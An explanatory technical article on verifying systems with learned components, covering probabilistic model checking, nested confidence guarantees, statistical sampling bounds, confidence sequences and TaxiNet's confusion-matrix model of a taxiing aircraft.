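# Using statistical evidence about learned systems in formal verification

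## Model checking, learned components and two kinds of probability

Model checking is a technique of formal verification, which aims to prove facts about hardware and software that testing could only support with evidence. An algorithm takes a mathematical model of a system and a requirement in formal notation, and decides whether every behaviour of the model meets the requirement. Chip designers use such tools routinely. Model checking is hard to apply to a system containing a neural network because there is usually no model of the network that the algorithm could analyse. Engineers can, however, run the network on ten thousand images and count its mistakes. Several lines of research use such counts in model checking, producing guarantees that rest partly on proof and partly on statistics. These guarantees contain two different probabilities, one about the system and one about the data,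 and they are hard to interpret largely because the two are easily confused.

### A taxiing aircraft in three states

In one example, an aircraft taxis under automatic control. A camera films the ground ahead, a neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. A very coarse model of this system has three states: centred, drifting, and off the taxiway. At each control step, a centred aircraft either stays centred or begins to drift, a drifting aircraft either returns to the centre or leaves the taxiway, and an aircraft that has left stays off. The requirement is that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.

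A model checker starts from the centred state and visits every state it can reach. Here it returns the path from centred to drifting to off as a counterexample. If the designers could show that the controller always recovers from a drift, they could remove the transition from drifting to off. The search would then end after two states, and the requirement would hold for runs of any length. Testing cannot show that the requirement holds for runs of any length, because every test run is finite.

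Realistic models are larger, mostly because each added component multiplies the number of possible states. The manual for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, gives an example in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Each process has three states, so the pair has nine. A rule on entry makes one of the nine (both using the resource) unreachable, and a checker confirms this by visiting the other eight. Ten such processes would have 59,049 combinations. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a study of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than 10<sup>10</sup> states. Tools can handle models of this size when the models are regular enough to store as compact diagrams instead of lists of states.

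### Probabilities, choices and temporal logic

In practice nobody can rule out that a drifting aircraft leaves the taxiway, and the useful question is how often it will. A Markov chain gives each transition a fixed probability that depends only on the present state. With invented figures: a centred aircraft begins to drift with probability 0.1 per step, and a drifting one returns with probability 0.9 or leaves with probability 0.1. Write $c_k$ and $d_k$ for the probability of being off the taxiway within $k$ steps, starting from centred and from drifting. Both are 0 for $k=0$, and after that

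$$c_k = 0.9\,c_{k-1} + 0.1\,d_{k-1}, \qquad d_k = 0.9\,c_{k-1} + 0.1.$$

Starting from the centred state, the probability of leaving is 0.01 within two steps, 0.019 within three and about 0.080 within ten. With no limit on the number of steps, the probability is 1, because the aircraft has endless chances to leave and never returns once it has left. Requirements on such systems therefore usually include a time limit.

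Some things have no sensible probability. Suppose the wind is either calm, with the figures above, or gusty, in which case a drifting aircraft leaves with probability 0.3 and returns with probability 0.7. If the designers do not want to guess how often gusts come, they can leave the wind as an open choice at every step, which makes the model a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule that settles all the choices, and fixing a policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. Over all possible policies for the wind, the probability of leaving within ten steps ranges from about 0.080 to about 0.227. A safety engineer will want the higher figure, which is the worst case. Choices can also belong to the controller, and then the engineer will want the best policy.

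The requirement itself needs a precise language too. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs with a handful of operators, which PRISM's *Property Specification* glosses roughly as follows:

- X *a*: *a* holds in the next state.
- F *a*: *a* holds eventually.
- G *a*: *a* holds always.
- *a* U *b*: *b* holds at some point, and *a* holds until then.

"Never leaves the taxiway" is G(not off). Operators can be combined, so G F *a* means that *a* happens infinitely often. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so a separate step is needed to account for a model's many runs. Computation tree logic, an older logic for branching behaviour, offers only "for some path" and "for all paths". According to *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023), Hansson and Jonsson introduced its probabilistic relative, PCTL, which replaces those two phrases with an operator for the probability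 of a path property. In PRISM's notation, `P<0.1 [ F<=10 "off" ]` means that the probability of leaving the taxiway within ten steps is below 0.1. This is true for the Markov chain above but false for the MDP, because PRISM requires the bound to hold however the choices are made, and steady gusts violate it. A user can also ask for the probability itself, with `P=?` for a Markov chain and `Pmax=?` or `Pmin=?` for an MDP.

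PRISM and Storm are two of the established tools that compute these answers. Storm handles Markov chains and MDPs in both discrete and continuous time (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate it on Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. The probabilities come from the die, and the choices come from one of its faces, which lets the player pick any fruit. The full game has about 22,500 states. For each state, Storm sets up an equation that expresses the state's value in terms of its successors' values, much like the recursion above, and it solves these equations together. It finds that the best achievable probability of winning is 0.6314 and returns a policy that achieves it.

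That figure is exact up to numerical precision. When Volk and colleagues relaxed the precision setting from a millionth to a tenth, Storm returned 0.5815 for the same game. The error comes from stopping the arithmetic early, not from sampling. The calculation relies on the modeller's assumption that each face of the die has probability 1/6. That is reasonable for a die, but nobody can look up the corresponding number for a neural network that reads camera images.

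### Why a neural network does not fit

Seshia and Sadigh's *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) starts from the three inputs of any formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. Each is hard to supply when the system has a learned component.

The first difficulty is specifying the property, because nobody knows how to define in logic what makes a picture a picture of a pedestrian. Seshia and Sadigh propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to formalise and doesn't mention a neural network. This is sensible, but to prove anything about the whole car, the checker still needs a description of what the network will do with every image the car might encounter.

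The network is also too big for that. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that try to prove facts about networks directly. Some translate the network into constraints for a solver and get a definite yes or no. Others compute approximate bounds and can handle larger networks, up to about 10,000 hidden neurons by the paper's account, while networks in real use in 2023 had millions or more. Another limit is that much of this work proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to one given image do not change the network's answer, but that answer can still be wrong.

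Seshia and Sadigh doubt that anyone can list the relevant variables of an environment such as a city street at rush hour, let alone model how they behave. The traditional remedy is to over-approximate the environment by letting it do more than it really can. This works well for a memory chip, but if the model for a car lets a pedestrian appear anywhere at any instant, every design will fail verification and engineers will be overwhelmed by false alarms.

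A limit on the error rate is an easy kind of requirement to state for a perception network, as Bensalem and colleagues point out for object detection. An error rate can also be measured from samples, which is why statistical methods apply here.

### Three meanings of confidence

The word "confidence" turns up in this literature for three quantities that have little to do with one another.

One kind of probability is the score that a network attaches to its own answer. For example, an object detector draws a box around part of an image and labels it "car" with a score of 0.9. Bensalem and colleagues mention a temporal logic for perception systems whose formulas refer to such scores. But the network computes the score from a single image, with the same weights that produce the label, and nothing in that calculation ensures that 90% of labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. Someone has to check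 many such labels and count how many are correct. A modeller who copies the 0.9 into a Markov chain as a transition probability is using the network's score in place of a measured frequency.

Then there is the probability that the system succeeds. If $p$ is the true probability of failure, this is $1-p$. For a classifier, Bensalem and colleagues define the failure probability as a weighted sum over all possible inputs $x$,

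$$p = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\}\; O(x),$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's answer, $f(x)$ the correct one, the bracket counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and $O(x)$ is the operational profile, the probability of meeting input $x$ in use. The profile matters as much as the network. A network that fails on every foggy image and on no other has $p = 0.01$ at an airport where one image in a hundred is foggy, and $p = 0.3$ where fog is thirty times as common.

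The confidence level, written $1-\delta$, is a property of a statistical procedure. Suppose the procedure takes $n$ test runs and returns an upper limit on $p$. A level of 95% means that if many teams drew fresh samples and applied the procedure, at least 95% of their limits would, in the long run, lie above the true $p$. Any single limit either lies above $p$ or does not. The analyst picks the level before looking at the data, and a high level does not mean that the system is reliable, since one can be 99.9% confident that a system fails half the time.

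### The nested guarantee

Put the last two together and the result is the claim that this whole field aims at. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, a run of the system is safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\;\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\epsilon\;\Big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

PCTL expresses the inner probability, and a model checker computes it. The outer probability ranges over the samples from which the engineers derived the bound $\epsilon$, the controller, or both. It is not part of the Markov model because it concerns where the model's numbers came from.

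Multiplying $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ into a single figure loses information, because swapping their values changes the guarantee but not the product. Suppose a thousand airports each record their own data and use it to tune a taxiing controller, by a method that has a nested guarantee with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$. We should expect at least 950 of the airports to get a controller that fails in at most one run in a thousand. The controllers at the remaining fifty or fewer may fail on every run, and the guarantee does not identify which airports these are. If instead $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.001$, we should expect at most about one airport to fall outside the guarantee, but the controllers at all the others may fail in up to one run in twenty.

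The two versions are equally good for a passenger who takes one run at a random airport, because the chance of a safe run is at least 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.949, in both. They are very different for an airport that makes a thousand runs. In the first version, the airport can expect at most one failure, provided that it is not among the unlucky ones; in the second, it may have to expect fifty. The product hides this difference because it treats both kinds of bad luck as if they were drawn afresh for each run. Only the inner kind is; the outer kind is drawn once, when the data are collected, and then affects every run of that controller. The remedies differ as well. More samples can lower $\delta$ for the same $\epsilon$, with the number needed depending on the method, while only a better system lowers $p$.

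Bensalem and colleagues write their target for any temporal-logic requirement $\varphi$ in the same nested form, $P(\mathit{err}(\varphi) \le \epsilon) > 1-\delta$, and they also use this form in the basic statements of the logic. These statements are ordinarily true or false in a state, but here they can have subscripts. For example, $\mathit{perception}_{\epsilon,\delta}$ means that the probability of a failed detection on the next input is below $\epsilon$, with confidence at least $1-\delta$. They acknowledge that this is weaker than a proof that failures never occur, which they consider infeasible in an uncertain environment. They also acknowledge that it is weaker than a plain probability of failure with no $\delta$, for which they found no practical method that gives tight bounds. Their approach to the nested guarantee adds a runtime monitor to the network, but they don't derive the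 guarantee in full, leaving the step that combines its two statistical parts to future work.

A model checker that requires exact probabilities cannot represent such a bound. If a network misjudged 10 images out of 100, the modeller can enter 0.1, but the true rate might well be 0.15. In 2016, Seshia and Sadigh wrote that when a learning algorithm comes with a measure of its uncertainty, the model of the overall system has to include that uncertainty, and they suggested using convex MDPs. In a convex MDP, a transition probability may lie anywhere in a given convex set, in the simplest case a range such as 0.05 to 0.17 (an interval MDP), and the checker looks for the worst case within the set. The mathematics already existed, including a polynomial-time algorithm for PCTL that Puggelli and colleagues had published in 2013. Seshia and Sadigh proposed applying it to learned components, but they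 gave the idea only a few sentences and no rule for how wide the set should be or what $\delta$ goes with it. The width can change the result considerably. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the Orchard die vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the best winning probability changed from 0.6314 to a range of 0.4315 to 0.7961.

The nested claim also depends on three assumptions that no checker verifies. The usual statistical bounds require independent samples, and consecutive frames of one video are not independent. The samples must also come from the same distribution that the system encounters in use; a mismatch is called distribution shift. The abstraction must be sound, meaning that the model includes everything the real system can do. If a real aircraft on ice can slide from the centreline straight off the taxiway in one step, the three-state model lacks a transition, and the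 0.080 is wrong however many images were used to estimate it.

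## Estimating a property by simulating whole runs

The three-state model of the taxiing aircraft can be wrong because a person chose its states and transitions. Statistical model checking does without such a list. It needs only a simulator, which here is a program that draws a camera image for the aircraft's position, runs the neural network on it, applies the controller's steering and some random wind, and moves the aircraft forward one step. To estimate the probability $p$ of leaving the taxiway within ten steps, the engineers do the following:

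1. Start the simulator from the initial state with fresh random numbers and let it run for ten steps.
2. Check the requirement on that run. The answer is yes or no.
3. If the aircraft left the taxiway, add one to the count of failures, $k$.
4. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.
5. Report the observed share of failures, $\hat p = k/n$, with an interval around it.

The runs must be independent, but the steps within a run need not be. This removes one difficulty with video, because ten successive frames in the same fog belong to one run and count as one sample. The method also needs little memory. According to the PRISM manual page *Statistical Model Checking*, it is particularly useful for very large models, since the simulator works from the model's description and never constructs the full set of states. But the engineers get an estimate instead of an exact figure, and its accuracy depends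 on the simulator, which can leave out ice just as the three-state model did.

### How many runs are enough

Every run fails with the same unknown probability $p$, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far $\hat p$ is likely to be from $p$. The probability that $\hat p$ is too high by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, and the same limit holds for its being too low. Together,

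$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this comes to 18,445 runs, and for $\epsilon = 0.001$ to about 1.84 million. At one second per run, these take about five hours and three weeks respectively. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states or network weights, so a network a thousand times larger needs no more runs, although each run takes longer. Reducing $\delta$ adds far fewer runs than reducing $\epsilon$. Cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0001 multiplies the number of runs by only 2.7.

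Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, but for a yes-or-no outcome it requires more runs than necessary. The interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 uses the exact binomial distribution. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures in $n$ runs would have probability $\delta/2$, and its lower end is the value at which $k$ or more would. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) that this interval needs at most 9,701 runs for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about half of Hoeffding's figure. The most runs are needed when the system fails half the time. When failures are rarer, the same number of runs gives a narrower interval. If 1,475 of 18,445 simulated taxi runs leave the taxiway, the Hoeffding interval is 0.070 to 0.090 and the Clopper-Pearson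 interval is about 0.076 to 0.084.

If no run fails, engineers usually want only an upper limit on $p$. This is the value at which $n$ safe runs in a row would have probability $\delta$, so $(1-p)^n = \delta$ and the limit is

$$1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, and with $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.0030. The one-sided Hoeffding limit for the same data is 0.039, thirteen times as high. Even 0.0030 is far too high for a system that must fail at most once in a million runs. A later section covers failures that rare.

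### Yes-or-no answers with fewer runs

Often the question is only whether $p$ is below some threshold, such as 0.1. In 2002, Younes and Simmons applied a test by the statistician Abraham Wald to this question. The engineers first choose a small region around the threshold, say 0.09 to 0.11, inside which they will put up with either answer. After each run they compare how probable the record so far would be at $p = 0.11$ and at $p = 0.09$:

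$$\Lambda_n = \left(\frac{0.11}{0.09}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.89}{0.91}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Each failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.22, and each safe run multiplies it by about 0.978. For an error chance of about 5% in either direction, the test rejects the system when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. A system that never fails passes after 133 runs. By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 670 runs on average if $p$ is 0.08, and about 1,900 if $p$ is exactly 0.1, where the evidence favours neither side. PRISM uses this test by default for requirements with a threshold. The test's drawback is that it doesn't estimate $p$.

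A Bayesian version of this method starts from a probability distribution over the unknown probability of success. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017) sets out the usual form. If all values are equally likely beforehand, then after $s$ successful and $f$ failed runs the distribution is Beta($s+1$, $f+1$). The analyst stops once a chosen share of this distribution, say 95%, lies on one side of the required value. If the required success probability is 0.9, 28 successes without a failure are enough. An analyst who starts from Beta(10, 1), which is equivalent to nine earlier successes, can stop after 19.

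The 95% here is a degree of belief that depends on the starting distribution, not a confidence level. With a uniform starting distribution, the analyst rejects any system that fails its first or second run, because 99% or 97% of the distribution, respectively, then lies below 0.9. A system with a true success probability of 0.95 meets the requirement but has an almost 10% chance of being rejected this way. When Belzner and Gabor tried a version of the method on an agent moving through a small grid, the error rate stayed within the 5% limit. They measured that rate over many randomly generated situations, so it is weak evidence about any particular one, and they acknowledge that the error bound may depend closely on the choice of starting distribution.

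### Stopping when the results look good

In Wald's test, the decision to stop depends on the results so far, and the thresholds account for this. The guarantees of the Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals hold only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Suppose that $p$ is exactly 0.1 and a team wants to show that it is below 0.1. They simulate 1,000 runs, get an upper limit of 0.12, and keep adding 1,000 runs at a time until the limit drops below 0.1. The random swings in $\hat p$ shrink slightly more slowly than the interval does, so if the team can keep adding runs indefinitely, they will eventually reach the false conclusion that $p$ is below 0.1 with probability 1.

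This result comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, and Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) apply it to all the common intervals in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. If an analyst recomputes such an interval after every run indefinitely, the probability that all the intervals contain $p$ can be zero. Even with ten equally spaced looks at an ordinary 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses $p$ is about 19%.

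Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough can also give a misleading result, even if the analyst is not hoping for any particular answer, because the interval's width depends on the estimate. If the early runs happen to contain unusually few failures, the interval will be narrow and the simulation will end before further runs can correct the estimate.

One repair is to divide $\delta$ among the looks, giving $\delta/2$ to the first, $\delta/4$ to the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds $\delta$. This is valid, but Kueffner and colleagues show that if the looks are evenly spaced, the interval's width never approaches zero, however long the simulation goes on. Each look gets a smaller share of $\delta$ than the last, which widens the interval and offsets the narrowing from the new runs. Shares that shrink more slowly avoid the problem.

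Confidence sequences are a better repair. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ such that

$$\Pr\big(p \in C_n \text{ for every } n\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The words "for every $n$" are inside the probability, so the analyst can look after each run and stop for any reason. One of the constructions that Kueffner and colleagues use is close to Wald's test. For each candidate value $q$ of the failure probability, the analyst computes

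$$M_n(q) = \frac{\int_0^1 u^k (1-u)^{n-k}\,du}{q^k(1-q)^{n-k}}.$$

The denominator is the probability of the observed record if $q$ is the true value, and the numerator is the average of that probability over all possible values. If $q$ is the true value, $M_n(q)$ starts at 1 and each further run leaves it unchanged on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. The analyst therefore discards every $q$ for which $M_n(q)$ reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 when $\delta = 0.05$, and the remaining values form the interval. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit is 0.0099, compared with 0.0030 when the analyst fixes the number of runs beforehand. The limit is higher because the interval must remain valid whenever the analyst stops.

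Kueffner and colleagues developed their methods for MDPs whose transition probabilities must be learned from runs. They report that most earlier algorithms for this task used the whole of $\delta$ again each time they looked at the data, which invalidates the published proofs that those algorithms are correct. Their tool corrects this mistake and still needed, on average, one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best, though it also alternates between sampling and solving in a new way.

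### How often tools miss their stated confidence

A second problem is that many working tools use the textbook interval $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This interval approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one. If no run fails, the interval contains only the value 0. With $p = 0.01$ and 50 runs, this happens about 60% of the time. The formula works well for other values of $p$, and its average performance looks respectable. Budde and colleagues insist that a sound method must reach its stated confidence for every $p$. This is the right standard, because a user has one system with one value of $p$ and gains nothing from good results at other values.

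A survey of the default methods of eleven tools found that eight tools can estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five of the eight do so soundly, though three of those five use the wasteful Hoeffding bound. Ten tools let the user specify $\epsilon$ instead, but only two of them do this soundly, both using the Hoeffding bound. PRISM's defaults are unsound in both settings because they rely on Student's t-distribution, a close relative of the normal approximation. A PRISM user can avoid this by selecting the APMC option, which applies the Hoeffding formula.

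Budde and colleagues also measured how much this matters in practice for expected rewards, which are averages of a numerical total such as the energy a run consumes. For each of 44 benchmark cases, they computed a 95% interval from 1,000 runs and repeated this 5,000 times. In 10 of the cases, the textbook interval contained the true value significantly less than 95% of the time. Its lowest coverage was 90.8% and its average 94.6%, so most users would hardly notice. Stopping as soon as the interval was narrow enough reduced coverage more, with 16 cases significantly below 95% and the worst at 72.3%. Coverage can be much lower on a model with a rare, large reward. In one small chain where the reward arrives about once in a thousand runs, intervals from 500 runs had a coverage of 39%, because most batches of 500 runs never include the reward.

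For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the user specifies $\epsilon$, the tool should calculate the number of runs from the worst case before it starts. It is also sound to work in two stages, where the analyst allocates part of $\delta$ to a rough first estimate and uses it to calculate how many more runs are needed. For rewards with known limits and a fixed number of runs, they recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the whole observed distribution at once. Its intervals are never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. They built these methods into modes, the statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset.

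### Requirements with no time limit

A run of ten steps is always enough to determine whether the aircraft left the taxiway within ten steps. A requirement such as "eventually reaches the gate" may remain undecided, because an aircraft that is still taxiing after an hour may yet arrive. PRISM cuts off each run at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the requirement is still undecided. Some runs end because they reach a state they can never leave, such as "off". Others circle for ever within a group of states. To recognise that a run is trapped in such a group, a tool has to remember the states it has visited, which loses simulation's memory advantage. It also needs some knowledge of the model's structure, such as a lower limit on the transition probabilities.

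An example from Kueffner and colleagues shows why some such knowledge is necessary. The probability of eventually seeing heads in an endless series of coin tosses is 1 if heads has any chance at all, and 0 otherwise. We cannot distinguish the two cases from a finite series of tails, however long. But if we knew a minimum value for the chance of heads whenever heads is possible, a long enough series of tails would be strong evidence that heads is impossible.

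Expected totals without a time limit are even harder to estimate, since one very long run can dominate the average. Budde and colleagues prove that a sound interval is possible if one knows bounds on the number of states, the transition probabilities and the rewards. But for a chain of five states, their formula has to allow for runs of more than a hundred million steps, and they do not consider it practical. They instead offer a sound lower bound that approaches the true value as the number of runs grows. For a system with a camera and a neural network, where the smallest transition probability is unknown, it is usually wiser to put a time limit in the requirement.

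### Choices left open

MDPs also pose a problem for simulation, because a simulator cannot take a step until the nondeterministic choice is resolved. PRISM chooses among the options uniformly at random and displays a warning. In the taxiing example with calm or gusty wind, this means assuming gusts half the time, so the estimated probability of leaving within ten steps would approach 0.156, well below the worst case of 0.227. If the system were required to keep this probability below 0.2, it would appear to meet the requirement in simulation but would violate it in steady gusts.

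Finding the worst or best case requires a search over policies. Storing a policy normally means storing a choice for every state, which is impossible for the models that make simulation attractive. Lightweight strategy sampling avoids this by using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any input into a number that looks random. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A 32-bit number represents each policy. Whenever a run reaches a state with $j$ options, the simulator joins that number to the description of the state, computes the hash, and uses the remainder after division by $j$ to select an option. The same number and state always lead to the same option, so the policy is consistent even though its choices are never stored. The analyst draws many such numbers, simulates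 a batch of runs for each, and keeps the best or worst result.

Picking the most extreme of many estimates also means choosing what to report based on the results, so it needs a similar correction. With $m$ policies, an error allowance of $\delta/m$ for each one ensures that all the intervals are correct together with probability at least $1-\delta$. This increases the number of runs per policy moderately. For a thousand policies, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the Hoeffding formula gives 52,984 runs per policy instead of 18,445, for a total of 52,984,000.

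The bigger limitation is that the search gives only a one-sided bound. If the worst sampled wind pushes the aircraft off the taxiway with a probability of at least 0.2, then the true worst case is at least 0.2. The search cannot show that no worse policy exists, because it may have missed one. D'Argenio and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of sampling with constant memory. In the taxiing model, the risk of missing the worst policy is small, because only the drifting state has a choice that matters and half of all numbers produce gusts there. But a model with 40 two-way choices has 256 times as many policies as there are 32-bit numbers. A safety requirement against a hostile environment needs an upper bound on the probability of failure, and the search gives only a lower bound. The search is more useful to a designer looking for a good controller, since the designer can use any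 policy that performs well in simulation.

### Letting a trained network make the choices

If a trained network controls the open choices, no search for a policy is necessary. The network is already a policy, and applying it to the model gives a Markov chain that one can sample. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) introduced this method as *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. Whenever the model offers a choice, the simulator passes the current state to the network and carries out the action it returns. If the model does not allow that action in that state, the run moves to a "stalled" state, so the analysis counts the mistake instead of correcting it. The method does not depend on how the network works internally.

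Their test case was Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car on a grid has to reach the finish without hitting a wall, and at each step it can change its speed by at most one unit in each direction. The road is slippery, so a change of speed fails with probability 0.2. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and learned by trial and error from a reward for finishing and a penalty for crashing. For a car starting at rest in each cell of the map, Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of crashing or of reaching the finish. They used $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ and drew the results as coloured maps.

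On the smallest track the crash probability was mostly below 0.1, but on two others it was above 0.5 over large areas, even though these were the best networks from training. With the chance of slipping raised to 0.5, an exact model checker could still compute the best achievable result for comparison. The network came close to that result only near the finish, so slipping alone did not explain its failures elsewhere.

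The maps also revealed faults that did not show up in the average reward, the usual measure of progress in training. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average reward on one track rose slightly, while the chance of finishing from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network that had always trained from the starting line never learned to drive the upper half, because it had happened to find the lower route first. Such maps are good at locating weak regions, but using them as a guarantee requires more care because the 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately. On a map with 500 open cells, up to 25 estimates could be expected to be off by more than 0.01.

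In a later study the group enlarged one track until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly increased, as the theory predicts, but the computing time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map because the car had further to drive. The network's skill had more effect on the number of runs. Half-trained networks needed the most, because a mixture of crashes and finishes is harder to estimate than a nearly constant outcome. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) applied similar sampling to learned controllers for a car climbing out of a valley, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system. Later work on the Racetrack method used its results to direct further training towards the weak regions, and built the method into MoGym, a toolbox for training and verifying such networks.

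The method treats the network as a black box, but as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out, it still needs a formal, executable model of the task. Such a model is easy to supply for Racetrack, because the rules of the game define the environment and the network receives the car's exact position and speed. A network that steers by camera receives images, which a formal model of a taxiway does not contain. Gros and colleagues left the step from model states to images for future work.

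## Replacing a neural network by its measured error rates

Camera images are hard to model formally, but the controller of a taxiing aircraft uses only the position that a neural network estimates from them. A controller that distinguishes few positions needs few different estimates, so the model can replace the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) constructs Markov chains from such tables for a car approaching a pedestrian. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway.

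### From images to a random map

TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the centreline in degrees. Păsăreanu and colleagues sort the distances into five classes, from far left to far right, with the centre class covering 1.6 metres on either side of the line. They sort the angles into left, straight and right, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline. This gives fifteen states.

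Many different images correspond to one state, because light and weather vary. Write $c(s)$ for the distribution of images that the camera produces in state $s$, and $N(x)$ for the network's answer to image $x$, sorted into the same classes. The camera and the network together then amount to a random map from the true state to an estimated state:

$$\alpha(s, s') = \Pr_{x \sim c(s)}\big[\,N(x) = s'\,\big].$$

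To estimate these probabilities, the engineers run the network on images whose true state they know and count the answers in a confusion matrix, a table of true against predicted classes. Boeing supplied 11,108 images. The counts for heading, with each count's share of its row in brackets, are:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
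| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The shares go into the PRISM model as transition probabilities. An aircraft with a straight heading gets the estimate "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. A similar table with five rows and five columns covers distance. The two tables contain 34 numbers regardless of the network's size, and filling them in doesn't require looking inside the network.

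TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy on these images is 69.99%. This figure depends on how many images of each kind the dataset contains, and 63% of the images show a straight heading. The shares within a row don't depend on that mix, and the Markov chain determines how often the aircraft is in each state. However, the shares do depend on the mix of lighting and weather among the images in the row.

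Using separate tables for distance and heading treats the two errors as independent, although poor lighting could easily make both estimates wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues used separate tables to keep the model simple, and they point out that a joint table would be more precise. A joint table would have 225 entries to estimate from the same 11,108 images.

### Following the aircraft for three moves

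Suppose the aircraft is centred and heading straight. At each step the model draws an estimated distance and heading, the controller picks an action, and the aircraft moves. If the estimates place the aircraft at the centre, the controller steers against any estimated deviation in heading. If they place it off to one side, the controller turns it back towards the line, unless the estimated heading is already towards the line.

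The most likely mistake is estimating the distance correctly but the straight heading as left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304, or about 0.256. The controller then turns right, and the aircraft ends up right of the line with its nose pointing right. Over all combinations of estimates, the probability is 0.61 that the aircraft stays centred and straight, 0.27 that it moves to the right, and 0.12 that it moves to the left.

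An aircraft that has moved to the right needs to turn left. But the network estimates a right heading as left with probability 0.107 and a position right of the line as centred with probability 0.339. If both errors happen together, the controller turns the aircraft further right.

Boeing supplied two requirements: the aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, and its heading must never deviate by more than 35 degrees. The model has an error state for each, and PRISM computes the probability of reaching it within a fixed number of steps. For very short runs, we can calculate this by hand from the published transition probabilities. The aircraft has about a 0.98% probability of exceeding the heading limit within two moves. It cannot leave the taxiway before the third move, and has about a 0.91% probability of leaving it then.

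When the aircraft leaves the taxiway on the third move, it leaves on the right in more than 99% of cases. The network recognises 95.7% of left headings but only 51.6% of right headings, so the controller usually corrects a drift to the left and often fails to correct one to the right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may cause the difference. A developer looking only at the overall accuracy would not know that the right-hand side needs more training images.

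For longer runs, Păsăreanu and colleagues give PRISM's results only as charts. A query about a 30-step run took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. The next section discusses the confidence intervals they calculated for very short runs.

### Rejecting doubtful images

The same study added a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues learned rules for this check from 5,554 other images. The rules use the values of neurons in three of the network's later layers to identify images where the estimate is off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule, with eight conditions, matched 755 of the 5,554 images, and the network's error exceeded at least one of these limits on all of them.

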